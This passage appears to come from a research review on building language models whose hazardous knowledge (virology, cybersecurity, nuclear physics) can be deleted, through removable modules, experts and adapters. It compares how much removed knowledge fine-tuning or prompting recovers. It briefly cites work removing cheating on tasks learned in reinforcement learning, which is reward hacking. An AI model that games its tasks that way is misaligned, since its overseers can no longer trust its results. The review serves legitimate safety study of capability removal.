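*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. Training text on a sensitive subject runs through both the main network and that subject's module. It always updates the module but updates the main network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module, so that the main network learns to work with or without it. A developer can then offer several versions of one model by leaving out different modules.

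In a model with 800 million parameters, the four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a subject's module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject, both on what the model lost and on what it kept. Roland and colleagues then retrained each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subjects. This reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as data filtering did.

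LoRA did equally well when every text had a label. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the four subjects, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each subject. Without a subject's adapter, the model has had no training on that subject. Fine-tuning can therefore also produce a removable part, provided the original weights never learn the capability.

The methods differed when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data. By a compute measure similar to Shilov and colleagues', the GRAM model kept 60% of its ability on the removed subjects, while filtering and LoRA each kept 85%. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, so the main network learned from it. GRAM's modules also worked better together than LoRA's. Switching on all four GRAM modules left performance on virology unchanged, whereas combining the four LoRA additions made the model worse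 on every subject.

As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the removed subjects became harder to recover. Recovery became harder partly because the test used a fixed amount of retraining data while the amount of training data grew. The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to individual sources. Each article gets its own random set of neurons from a shared pool, and switching off that set largely removed facts found only in that article. In the paper's comparison, NPO and gradient ascent damaged knowledge shared with other articles about as fast as they removed the article's own facts. This is good evidence that planned deletion can be more precise than those two methods. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended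 Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to remove cheating on tasks in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### The costs of planning ahead

With SGTM and GRAM, the developer has to choose the target before training. A subject found to be dangerous only afterwards has no module to delete. The developer also needs labels for at least part of the data, and these can be inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. Absorption helps with the documents a classifier misses, but not with harmless ones flagged by mistake, because SGTM puts what the model learns from them into the part it will delete.

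Masking can also make training less efficient. SGTM lowered general performance by as much as a 5% cut in training compute would. Ghosal and colleagues found that gradient masking made their model worse than a standard one even before they removed any neurons. Developers who want to keep a full version for trusted users also face a trade-off, because the strictest form of SGTM removed biology knowledge best but left the full version poor at biology.

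The evidence also comes mostly from small models and from measurements of how well they predict text, which may not reflect what they can do. Some Anthropic researchers worked on GRAM, but the company has not tested it at the scale of its leading models or applied it to any Claude model. A user could also supply the removed knowledge in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is.

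### Moving a capability into removable experts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the first of these drawbacks by starting from models that were already trained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small feed-forward networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the experts used much more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text passes only through the old ones. Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts and apply RMU to what remains.

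They tested the method on three models with up to 35 billion parameters. The table gives percent accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life sciences removed.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
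| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Experts put back for fine-tuning, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deletion alone removed far less of the knowledge than RMU alone, which means much of it had stayed outside the new experts. The choice of experts still mattered. When Jin and colleagues deleted the new experts from Intern-S2, accuracy fell to 64.3%, but when they deleted the same number of random experts, it stayed at about 79%. General performance was the same in both cases.

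The drop in accuracy from deletion lasted better than the drop from RMU. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning after both steps returned accuracy almost exactly to its level after deletion alone, so it reversed only RMU's effect. In Gemma 4, some of RMU's effect survived too. The fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the remaining weights. Retraining on hazardous text would be a harder test.

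Jin and colleagues base their main comparison on the last row, where the new experts are present during fine-tuning and absorb much of the capability that would otherwise return. Only a developer who still has those experts can fine-tune this way. Someone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without them, so the row above better indicates what an attacker could recover.

Deletion, the lasting part of the removal, also did more damage to related knowledge. On the biology and health subjects of the MMLU exam, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2%. Jin and colleagues see this as a sign that RMU alone only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while deletion also removes related knowledge. Users who want help with ordinary biology lose that knowledge too.
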